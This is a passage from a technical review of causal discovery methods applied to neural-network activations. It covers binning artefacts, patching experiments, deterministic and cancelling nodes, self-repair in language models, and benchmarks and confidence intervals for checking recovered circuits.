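Adding the false arrow X₁ → X₃ raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.0095 per row. With full probability tables, the arrow needs two extra parameters, so its BIC penalty is log n. Ignoring sampling noise, the gain exceeds this penalty once there are about 685 rows. The multi-logit model fits these data equally well with one extra free parameter, which halves the penalty, so BIC adds the false arrow once there are about 300 rows.

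In *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove that if three jointly normal variables all depend on each other and the ends are independent given the middle one, binning the middle one always destroys that independence. The problem is therefore not limited to a correlation of 0.8 or a cut at zero. Collecting more data makes the resulting false arrow between the ends look more certain.

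Finer bins reduce the problem, but each arrow then requires more coefficients. The table shows a calculation for the same chain, with X₂ cut into bins of equal probability and X₁ and X₃ left continuous. The last column gives the number of multi-logit coefficients for an arrow between two nodes that each have as many levels as X₂ has bins in that row.

| Bins | Correlation of X₁ and X₃ within bins of X₂ | Coefficients per arrow |
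|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 90 |

Even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant at the 5% level in more than half of all samples of 1,000 rows.

*Causal Discovery via Conditional Independence Testing with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows, for a related test, that using enough bins can make the error from binning as small as desired. The proof assumes that a variable's distribution changes smoothly with the variable that influences it. This fails if X₂ determines X₃ exactly, because two nearby values of X₂ can then give different values of X₃ with certainty. As a rule of thumb, the paper uses log n bins for n rows, rounded down, which gives nine bins for 10,000 rows. More bins would leave too few rows in each to estimate its probabilities well.

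The false arrow comes entirely from binning X₂. If the researcher bins X₁ and X₃ but keeps the exact value of X₂, then X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂, as they should be. A researcher who knows the computation order could therefore use logistic regression to predict each node's level from the continuous activations of earlier nodes. This removes the false arrow as long as the regression captures the shape of each parent's effect. However, the result no longer reduces to small probability tables.

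### Checking an arrow with patches

A researcher who wants to keep the bins can use patching to test whether X₁ → X₃ is real. The patch overwrites X₂ with its value on an independently drawn prompt, so X₁ no longer carries information about how far X₂ is above zero. If the true graph is the chain, the leftover dependence between X₁ and X₃ then disappears. If there is a real arrow from X₁ to X₃, a dependence would remain. About 700 patched rows would usually be enough to detect a dependence as strong as the one that misled BIC.

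This check has to use only the patched rows. The penalised-likelihood method pools them with the unmodified rows when it fits X₃, which weakens the false dependence but doesn't remove it. If the researcher patches X₂ in half the rows, adding the arrow still raises the log-likelihood by 0.0018 per row, and BIC with full tables adds the arrow once there are about 4,700 rows.

Patching X₁ alone doesn't expose the false arrow from X₁ to X₃ in the chain. Nothing in the chain influences X₁, so replacing its value with one from another prompt and letting the change spread gives data with the same distribution as before. The experiment would even seem to confirm the false arrow, because changing X₁ changes X₃ among rows with the same level of X₂.

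For a fork, X₁ ← X₂ → X₃, with neighbouring correlations of 0.8, the unmodified data look exactly like the chain's, so BIC adds the same false arrow. Unlike in the chain, patching X₁ removes the arrow, but patching X₂ doesn't, because X₁ and X₃ both respond to the exact value the researcher wrote in.

For both graphs, the researcher can overwrite X₁ and X₂ in the same run with values from two separately drawn prompts. The levels of X₁ and X₃ are then independent given the level of X₂ unless a real arrow connects X₁ to X₃. If X₃ has other binned parents, the researcher must also patch those independently or freeze them at their exact values, as in path patching.

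### Tests that correct for binning

Sun and colleagues' test uses binned data to estimate the correlations between the original continuous variables. It works in three steps:

1. It reduces each variable to two levels by cutting it at its mean, and counts how often each pair of variables is high together.
2. It finds the correlation between two normal variables that would produce this count. In the chain, the ends are both high in 36.1% of rows, which corresponds to 0.64, and neighbours in 39.8%, which corresponds to 0.8.
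3. It uses these correlations to regress each variable on all the others, and tests whether a coefficient is zero. In the chain, the coefficient of X₁ in the regression for X₃ is zero, so the test correctly finds no direct link.

The test assumes that each binned variable was made by binning an increasing function of a normal variable, and that these normal variables are jointly normal. In simulations that met these assumptions, it wrongly rejected independence in about 5% of cases, as intended. Standard tests made this error far more often, and their error rate rose with the number of rows. The new test needed about 1,000 rows to detect real dependences reliably.

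Sun and colleagues also used the test inside the PC algorithm, on sparse graphs with up to ten binary nodes. With few nodes and many rows, it was nearly as accurate as a standard test on the original continuous data. It missed more true links than the standard tests did on binned data, but those tests tended to keep almost every link, true or false.

Reducing every variable to two levels discards information. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead use the counts for every combination of levels, which gives nine counts for a pair of three-level variables. They prove that a version of this method estimates the correlations with lower variance in large samples. In simulations, their test kept the false-positive rate near 5% and detected more real dependences than the earlier test, especially with few rows.

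Joint normality is a strong assumption for a neural network. It allows only one correlation per pair of variables, so it excludes a node that responds to A only when B is on. Mixing patched and unmodified rows also violates the assumption, so the researcher would have to test each experiment separately.

These tests are most useful in fields such as psychology, where a questionnaire may record anxiety only as mild, moderate or severe. A researcher who has recorded a network's activations still has the exact values and can use them directly, without assuming normality.

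A survey by Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, notes that binning changes the hypothesis being tested, from independence of the original variables to independence of the binned ones. The survey describes several ways to choose bins. Equal-width and equal-frequency bins ignore how the variables depend on each other. Hartemink's method is designed to preserve those dependences, and methods based on description length choose the bins and the graph together.

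None of these is a safe default. Averin and colleagues cite evidence that no single method preserves every aspect of the continuous relationships, and warn that different choices make studies hard to compare. Binning may make tests more stable in very small samples, but often by weakening the subtle nonlinear dependences that matter for finding the right graph. Samples from a neural network don't have to be small, so that benefit matters little here. A researcher who uses bins should at least repeat the analysis with different bin boundaries and see which arrows remain.

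### "Set X₂ to high" is several interventions

Binning can also make the effect of an intervention ambiguous. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines invent an example in which total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of two types, HDL and LDL, is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL, and about 0.48 in the whole population. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore lower the risk or raise it, depending on which type is high.

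A randomised trial would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug the experimenters used, but its data wouldn't show that another way of reaching the same total cholesterol has the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines say that, without further knowledge, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the effect on heart disease is well defined, although the effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is not.

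Setting X₂ to high is ambiguous in the chain too. Overwriting X₂ with 0.1 and overwriting it with 2 both count as setting it to high, but X₃ is then high 55% of the time in the first case and 99.6% in the second. Patching in the average of all high values gives 86%, while drawing a high value at random gives 80%, so even the average isn't a neutral choice. The same objection applies to the two bins that Harradon and colleagues used for each concept, since each bin covers many different activations.

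### When a coarse variable is safe

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) sets out a typical requirement, which is that intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the outcome gives the same result as simplifying the model first and then making the matching intervention.

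Under the abstract invariance condition, two values can share a bin only if they have the same downstream effects. These effects are compared after the later nodes are binned too, and they must match for every setting of the other inputs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) explains this condition and then relaxes it.

A cut at zero meets the condition if later components respond only to the sign of a value. But suppose C is on when A + B exceeds 1, and B can take any value. For any two different values of A, some value of B turns C on with one and leaves it off with the other, so the condition doesn't allow any two values of A to share a bin. Transformers add up the outputs of many components before applying a nonlinearity, so binning their activations probably violates the condition, taken strictly, in most cases.

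Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating "set X to this level" as a random draw from the values in the bin, weighted by how likely each value is given X's parents. In their example, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. The first company mostly sells the better plan and the second mostly sells the worse one, so setting the plan to "cheap" gives a 74% chance of payment at the first company and 26% at the second.

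The company affects payment only through the plan, but once the two cheap plans share a label, the graph needs an arrow from company to payment. In general, if the bins of X violate the condition, the graph needs an arrow from each parent of X to each child of X, and links between X's children to represent a hidden common cause. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a graph with these additions captures all the constraints on the binned variables.

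On this account, the extra arrow X₁ → X₃ in the binned chain can be correct for the binned variables even though it misdescribes the network's computation. If "set X₂ to high" means drawing X₂ from prompts on which it is high and X₁ has its current level, then X₃ is high 82% of the time when X₁ is high and 68% when X₁ is low, so the arrow belongs in the graph. If the researcher instead draws from all prompts on which X₂ is high, X₃ is high 80% of the time at either level of X₁, and the arrow disappears. The network's binned graph therefore depends on the replacement rule, so a researcher needs to report the rule along with the bins.

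Another option is to allow fewer interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) calls a simple model a strong abstraction only if it handles every intervention on its variables correctly. It gives an example that fails this condition, in which the detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height and the simple one contains its energy. Setting the mass alone has no proper counterpart in the simple model, but the two models agree if experiments can only set all three quantities together. The equivalent for a binned activation would be to permit only patches with a few typical values from each bin. The graph would then not describe the effects of any other patch.

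### Features that are only on or off

SAE features have a natural boundary at zero because most of them are exactly zero on most prompts. A cut there also doesn't depend on a feature's scale, which can differ between SAEs, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes.

Recording a feature only as on or off can merge activations that occur in very different contexts. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature in a small language model that activates more strongly inside Python documentation text and more weakly in unrelated contexts.

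They therefore trained sparse coders whose features can only be 0 or 1. Most were transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. When one of these coders replaces the original component, switching a feature on always adds the same vector, so the intervention is no longer ambiguous.

Quirke and colleagues found that inserting a binary coder into the language model made next-word prediction worse than inserting an ordinary one did. Binary features were at least as interpretable on average, but often less so when weighted by how often they were active. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature exceeded 10%. They suggest that information normally stored in weak activations moves into these frequent, uninterpretable features. In a causal graph, such a feature could be a parent of many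 others, and leaving it out because nobody can interpret it would make it a hidden common cause.

### Networks trained to have discrete states

Discrete nodes are best justified when the network itself is changed to produce discrete activations. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) give each chosen component a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors called codes. On each run, they replace the component's output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. They then fine-tune the whole network to work with these restricted outputs. If k is 1, the component's output at each token is exactly one code, so each level contains a single value. The abstract invariance condition therefore holds, and setting the component to a particular code is one well-defined intervention.

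Tamkin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states. Some codes were active for only one state, and these codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Replacing the codes in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, which suggests that several layers store the same information.

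The table compares next-token accuracy with and without codebooks.

| Network | Codebooks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, state machine | Attention, k = 1 | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| 4 layers, state machine | Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 46.4% | 45.3% |
| 1 layer, children's stories | Attention, k = 8 | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| 24 layers, Wikipedia | Attention, k = 8 | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| 24 layers, Wikipedia | Attention, k = 64 | 50.5% | 48.4% |
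| 24 layers, Wikipedia | MLP, k = 100 | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A small loss in this table can accompany a large loss on another measure. In the second row, accuracy falls by about one percentage point, but the share of valid moves between states in generated sequences falls from 96.8% to 63.7%. On Wikipedia text, a 410-million-parameter model with attention codebooks (k = 8) is about as accurate as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. The graph would describe the fine-tuned network, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

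Only the k = 1 versions give each node a single category, and those results come from the state-machine task. With k = 8, a component's state is a set of eight codes, and there are far too many possible sets to treat each one as a category.

Even with k = 1, structure learning requires estimating a very large number of coefficients. The attention codebooks in the state-machine network have 2,000 codes each. By Gu and colleagues' count, one arrow between two such nodes needs 2,000 × 1,999, or about 4 million, multi-logit coefficients. A million rows of data would contain each pair of codes only 0.25 times on average. The network has 96 pairs of heads in different layers, so a search over all of them would involve about 384 million coefficients, while the transformer has under a million weights, not counting the codebooks.

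If a researcher instead made a separate on/off node for each of a few interesting codes, switching a code off would still be ambiguous, because "off" would cover 1,999 other codes with different effects.

It would be better to merge only codes that have the same effects on later nodes. The researcher would have to check each merger by swapping the codes and recording what changes. If merging left one level for each of the machine's 100 states, an arrow would need 9,900 coefficients. But 100 levels may be too few, because Tamkin and colleagues found that codes for a state together with a particular digit controlled the predictions more completely than codes for the state alone.

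## Deterministic nodes and effects that cancel

Most structure-learning methods assume that each node has random noise independent of the noise in every other node. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, this noise lets a method distinguish X₃'s parent from its grandparent, because X₃ inherits variation from X₂ that X₁ lacks. Activations have no such noise, because the prompt and any patches determine them completely.

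### A chain of copies

Suppose X₁ is high on a random half of prompts, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. All three always agree in unpatched runs, so X₁ predicts X₃ as well as X₂ does, and we cannot tell from these runs which one is the parent of X₃, however many we observe.

Deterministic relations can make the PC algorithm delete true links. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) discusses a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ in which only the first step is deterministic. Given X₁, X₂ is constant, so it looks independent of X₃ and PC deletes the true link between them. Given X₂, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₃, so PC also deletes the link between X₁ and X₃, leaving X₃ with no parent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, saw the same problem in census data that included annual income and the same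 income multiplied by a constant. PC linked the two income variables to each other but not to age, sex or occupation.

Patches can distinguish the two candidates, but few of the rows help. With 1,000 unpatched rows and 50 more for each node, in which a coin flip sets that node, the fit for X₃ uses 1,100 rows because it leaves out those where X₃ was set. Patching X₁ moves all three nodes together, so those rows don't help. Patching X₂ can separate it from X₁, but half the time the coin gives X₂ the level it already had, so only about 25 rows distinguish the candidates.

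In this clean example, the 25 rows where X₂ differs from X₁ are plenty to identify X₂ as the parent. The log-likelihood is 0 with X₂ as the parent, because the model fits every row, and at best −119.3 with X₁, because those 25 rows count as errors. The margin is much smaller for a sparse feature. If X₁ is high on only 1% of prompts and the patches come from randomly drawn prompts, X₂ differs from X₁ in about one row out of 50. Drawing the patches equally often from high and low values brings the number back to 25.

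### Perfect prediction and infinite coefficients

Exact copying also causes a problem for logistic regression, called separation. Let the log-odds that X₃ is high be c when X₂ is high and −c when X₂ is low. The log-likelihood of the 1,100 rows is then −1,100 log(1 + e⁻ᶜ), which is −7.4 at c = 5 and −0.05 at c = 10. It keeps rising as c grows, so no finite coefficient maximises it.

The group penalty that Gu and colleagues use makes the estimate finite, but the estimate's size then depends on λ. In this example, the true probability that X₃ differs from X₂ is zero, while the fitted probability is √2 λ / 1,100, or 1.3% at λ = 10 and 0.13% at λ = 1. The penalty narrowly picks the right parent. With X₂ in the model, the gradient for X₁ is about 95% of the threshold for adding an arrow, and it would be exactly at the threshold without the 25 informative rows.

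Gu and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case. Their interior-point condition excludes probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, where the estimate has no finite true value to approach. The likelihood can still identify the graph without that guarantee, as the chain shows. Gaussian scores have a similar problem, because the estimated noise variance falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity. Li and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant to the variance.

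### Methods for deterministic relations

Li and colleagues show that an exhaustive search over graphs can handle some deterministic nodes. Given unlimited data, it finds the true equivalence class if no other class accounts for the data with as few arrows. The chain of copies does not meet this condition, since any of the three nodes could be in the middle. Because exhaustive search is slow, they also propose a faster method, which first finds clusters of nodes that determine one another and then searches exhaustively only around those clusters. The guarantee for this method does not cover arrows inside a cluster, and in a network graph that included all the inputs, every arrow would be inside one.

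*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that several earlier methods recover only an equivalence class and ignore hidden common causes. Sometimes no graph encodes exactly the independences among the variables. *Factored space models* (2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable equal to the mean plus noise. The third variable is independent of the list given the mean, and also independent of the mean given the list. A researcher who includes both a component's activations at each token and their average would create the same situation.

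These methods use observational data, whereas interventions address the problem directly. Lippe and colleagues point out that ENCO doesn't strictly need faithfulness, because intervening on a deterministic node removes its dependence on its parents. On a standard 413-node network with many deterministic variables, ENCO averaged 2 errors and the earlier method SDI averaged 422. ENCO also evaluates arrows using only interventional rows, so in the chain of copies, the 25 informative rows would make up a quarter of its evidence about X₃'s parents, compared with 2% in the pooled likelihood.

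### Inputs left out of the graph

In practice, binned nodes in a sparse graph look noisy. The apparent noise comes from whatever the graph leaves out, and ultimately from the prompt, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats as the only exogenous variable. Because every component responds to the same prompt, the apparent noise in one node is often related to that in another.

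Suppose half the prompts are in French. An early node A and a later node C each match the language on 90% of prompts, with independent mistakes, and A has no effect on C. A and C still agree on 82% of prompts because the language is a common cause of both. If the graph has no node for the language, this common cause is hidden, and adding the arrow A → C raises the log-likelihood of 1,000 unpatched rows by about 222. The arrow is also consistent with the computation order.

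Adding 50 rows in which a coin flip sets A barely helps. A and C agree only half the time in those rows, but the false arrow still gains about 210 across the pooled data. As with the false arrows that binning creates, the researcher has to look at the patched rows separately or add the language to the graph.

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) says that real data inevitably violate the assumption of no hidden common causes, because nobody can observe every variable. In a network, a researcher can record everything, but leaving out the input creates hidden common causes, and including all of it makes every node deterministic. Random patches help with both problems because they supply the independent variation that the network lacks.

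### Two effects that cancel

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) repeats a classic example of cancellation. Birth-control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects are equal in size, pill use and thrombosis look unrelated.

For a network version, let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, B = 1 − A and Y = A + B. Y is always 1, even when A alone is patched, because B changes by the opposite amount. A researcher who patches A and watches Y would conclude that A has no influence on Y.

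Y does depend on A in the rows where B was patched. It equals A when B is set to 0 and A + 1 when B is set to 1. Suppose there are again 1,000 unpatched rows and 50 patched rows for each node. A model with B as Y's only parent has a log-likelihood of −119.3 at best, while a model with both parents fits every row. Computing the likelihood over all the experiments together therefore reveals the arrow A → Y, even though the experiment on A does not. Freezing B while patching A, as path patching does, also reveals the arrow.

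This example violates Gu and colleagues' naturalness condition, which requires that setting an ancestor affects its descendants. The condition is sufficient for their theorem, but a joint likelihood can succeed without it. ENCO would fail here because it learns how each node responds from unmodified data, in which Y never varies. It would learn to predict Y = 1 whatever the parents are, so neither arrow would improve its predictions.

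### Exclusive-or

When Y is the exclusive-or of A and B, it is high when exactly one of them is high. If A and B are independent and each is high half the time, the multi-logit model misses the arrows from both to Y, however much data there is. Interventions that set A or B by coin flip don't help, because Y is still high half the time at either level of A. A full probability table with both parents predicts Y perfectly, but a search that adds one arrow at a time would never reach it, because neither arrow improves the fit alone.

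Marx and colleagues propose a weaker form of faithfulness that covers this case. It requires a dependence to show up when the method considers two nodes together. With 100 candidate parents, there are 4,950 pairs to check. Because any two of A, B and Y determine the third, observational data alone can't identify which of them is the child, but the computation order can. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) shows that the pairwise version can also fail with three parents, when Y depends on whether an odd number of them are high. The same 100 candidates form 161,700 triples. The paper adds that such relationships may be uncommon in nature.

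Effects that cancel are less far-fetched in a transformer. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, each MLP neuron's value is a product SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are two readings of the residual stream and SiLU(g) has the same sign as g. The product is negative exactly when g and u have opposite signs, so discretising all three at zero makes the neuron an exclusive-or of g and u. The arrows from g and u to the neuron would both disappear completely only if g and u were each positive on exactly half of the inputs, which is unlikely.

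A researcher can also detect exclusive-or by running the same prompt with and without the patch. Flipping A flips Y on every prompt. Half the flips go up and half go down, so the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 1. Treating patched and unpatched runs as unrelated rows in a data set discards this information. Determinism helps here because any difference between the two runs must come from the patch. This method doesn't work for Y = A + B, where patching A leaves Y unchanged on every prompt.

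### Backup heads and self-repair

The cancelling example is artificial, but researchers have known since 2022 that components of trained networks can compensate for each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that GPT-2 small has three "name-mover" heads that write the right name to the output in the indirect-object task, and eight backup heads that take over when those three are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three name-movers changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

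McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. They found that other layers compensate for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it might have trained a network to work with parts missing. The researchers also found that late MLP layers normally push down the model's top prediction.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the compensation to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. They traced another part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

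Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that compensation is a fixed response to a component, present before that component is ablated. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that account for more than half of the effect. They moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at settings in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

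If this is right, self-repair is consistent with the assumption that a patch leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The later component still follows the same rule but receives a different input, so an ordinary arrow can represent the repair. Most of the evidence comes from one task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law.

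Gong and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a backup component does nothing until the primary one fails. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can't distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures how much each head's ablation effect grows after the name-mover heads are removed. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the result depends on the researcher knowing which heads to remove first.

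### Is the cancellation exact?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation in six Pythia models on the indirect-object task. They silenced heads that retrieve the right name, and compared the direct contribution this removed with the drop in the model's preference for that name. They then repeated the test with the backup heads and the copy-suppression heads frozen at their normal outputs. Copy-suppression heads normally push down the name the model is about to predict.

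| Model | Contribution removed | Measured loss | Loss with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, compensation cancels slightly more than the whole loss on average. A researcher looking only at Pythia-1B's output would conclude that the retrieval heads are mildly harmful. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss remains. Freezing the responding heads brings back a large loss in every model, much as setting B reveals A's effect on Y.

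None of these averages is exactly zero, and there is little reason to expect one to be. If the responses are linear, as Ahmad and colleagues find, the effects cancel exactly only if one coefficient perfectly matches another. Training might push the coefficients closer to a match, though. Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression develops to correct earlier layers that favour the right name too strongly, although they only observed the two developing together.

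A nonzero effect can also disappear from a graph. If the spread across prompts stays the same, detecting a change of 0.03 instead of 0.76 takes almost 800 times as many prompts. At 12B, under the same assumption, detecting the smaller change takes only about twice as many. A fixed threshold for effect size would discard the 0.03 change however many prompts the researcher ran. These figures are for groups of heads acting on the output of one task, so they don't show how often compensation hides an arrow between two internal nodes.

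Partial compensation mostly shrinks the total effect of a patch. It needn't shrink the arrow's estimated strength if the components that compensate are also nodes and some runs patch them independently. A dormant backup, however, can have zero effect in the intact network, so only runs that remove both the primary component and the backup can reveal the backup's arrow.

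## How to check a recovered graph

Hidden common causes, coarse bins and dormant backups can each produce a graph that looks plausible but is wrong. Nobody knows the true graph of a model such as GPT-2 small, so a researcher can't compare the recovered graph with it. The researcher can instead try the method on a network with a known circuit, or measure how well the recovered graph predicts the effects of new patches.

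### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so the circuit is known from the program. These networks are very unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to build known circuits into more ordinary networks. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified indirect-object circuit.

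They match each part of the circuit to components of a new network, leave some attention heads unmatched, and train with three losses:

- The behaviour loss penalises wrong outputs in unmodified runs.
- The interchange loss replaces a variable in the circuit with its value on another input, does the same to the matching component, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.
- The strictness loss swaps an unmatched component in the same way and penalises any change in the output.

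Without the strictness loss, unmatched components often did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until it passed both kinds of swap test on every validation example. Mean ablation also supported the circuits. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuit affected the output, which might mean that the known circuits aren't entirely correct or only that zero ablation is unreliable.

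When the true circuit is known, a researcher can compute the structural Hamming distance (SHD), as Yin and colleagues did for CircuitLasso. If a candidate arrow has probability p of being real, including it changes the expected SHD by 1 − 2p. A method therefore minimises its expected SHD by reporting only the arrows that are more likely real than not, and on a sparse circuit it can achieve a low SHD by reporting almost no arrows. SHD also ignores the strength of each arrow, so missing the one that carries most of the effect raises it by the same amount as missing a negligible one.

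Gupta and colleagues instead measured how often a method ranks a random true arrow above a random false one. This score doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can make a method look better than it is. With 3 true arrows among 300 candidates, a method that scores 0.95 still ranks about 15 false arrows above a typical true one.

Success on InterpBench may not carry over to ordinary models, because its networks are tiny and each runs a single algorithm. The training also discourages self-repair, because a backup that restored the old answer after a swap would increase the interchange loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of the 129 compiled Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, a component's effect essentially never depended on the state of the rest of the network. They measured the compiled programs rather than the trained networks, but the trained networks have to reproduce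 the same circuits.

A comparison between two methods on one benchmark may not hold on another task. ACDC and EAP-ig were statistically indistinguishable on InterpBench, but ACDC did far better on the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on the benchmark won't work on large models either. This is doubtful for gradient methods, because the benchmark's networks have unusually small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfect accuracy. Gupta and colleagues think the small gradients could explain why EAP did badly.

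### Predicting held-out patches

A researcher can test a graph without knowing the true one by using it to predict the effects of patches held out from the fit. For each patch, the researcher deletes the arrows into the patched nodes, sets those nodes' values, computes the later nodes' values in order, and compares them with the values in the patched network. The Causal Fidelity Score omits this comparison because it intervenes only on the fitted model.

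Good predictions on new unpatched prompts are much weaker evidence. In the earlier example where A and C both track whether a prompt is in French, the false arrow A → C improves predictions of C on new unpatched prompts as much as on old ones. In rows where a coin flip sets A, the same arrow lowers the log-likelihood by 0.26 per row.

Joint patches are a harder test than single ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Patching 11 heads therefore involves 11 separate effects and 2,036 possible interactions. An effect can even change sign. One backup head in GPT-2 small lowers the preference for the correct name by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name-mover heads are removed.

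Random sets of heads may not reveal much of this interaction. Ablating the three name-movers and their eight backups together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, but Gong and colleagues found that the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. A test that uses only random sets could therefore make a model that ignores interactions look better than it is, so it should also include sets whose members might compensate for each other.

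### Intervals for the score

A score from a few hundred patches is only an estimate, and researchers often check it as the runs come in. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (July 2026) accounts for both the uncertainty in the estimate and the repeated checking. The researcher first specifies the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The claim is then about the average score over both distributions.

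If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 runs. A margin of 0.01 takes 25 times as many.

The guarantee doesn't hold if a researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% error probability among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share proportional to 1/n². The interval then holds at every n simultaneously, but the margin after 738 runs grows to 0.11, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,170 runs.

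A second method, based on betting, needs far fewer scores when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average score, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once the gambler has twenty times the starting amount.

Asiaee tested both methods on circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Corrupting a run reduced the model's preference for the right name, and the score was the share of that loss recovered by restoring the circuit's heads. A 13-head circuit scored 0.972. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify a score of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875.

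A circuit with only three heads scored 0.964 and passed the same threshold after 110 runs, so a certificate of high recovery is poor evidence that a circuit is complete. The score is also capped at 1, which is full recovery, so it can't penalise a circuit for leaving out heads that normally suppress the answer. Asiaee says that the method makes the estimate reliable but doesn't settle whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

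The framework can also compare two explanations on the same inputs and interventions, which usually gives a less variable result than scoring them separately. For two compressed versions of a digit classifier, the difference was 0.033, with a margin of 0.067 for the Hoeffding interval and 0.016 for the betting interval. Only the betting interval is narrow enough to show that one version is better.

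### Patches on which candidate graphs disagree

If several graphs fit the existing data, most new patches may not help distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), which looks for patches that do. ISS keeps every candidate model consistent with the data and finds the least resource-intensive intervention on which two of them disagree. It runs that intervention and discards the candidates that predicted the result wrongly. It repeats this until no intervention within a resource limit separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones then correctly predict the result of every intervention within the limit, even if there are several.

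One test of ISS uses images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if its value is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label is whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can use either shape or colour to predict the label. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new ones, but their predictions differed from the shape rule on 26% of images in which one digit had been edited.

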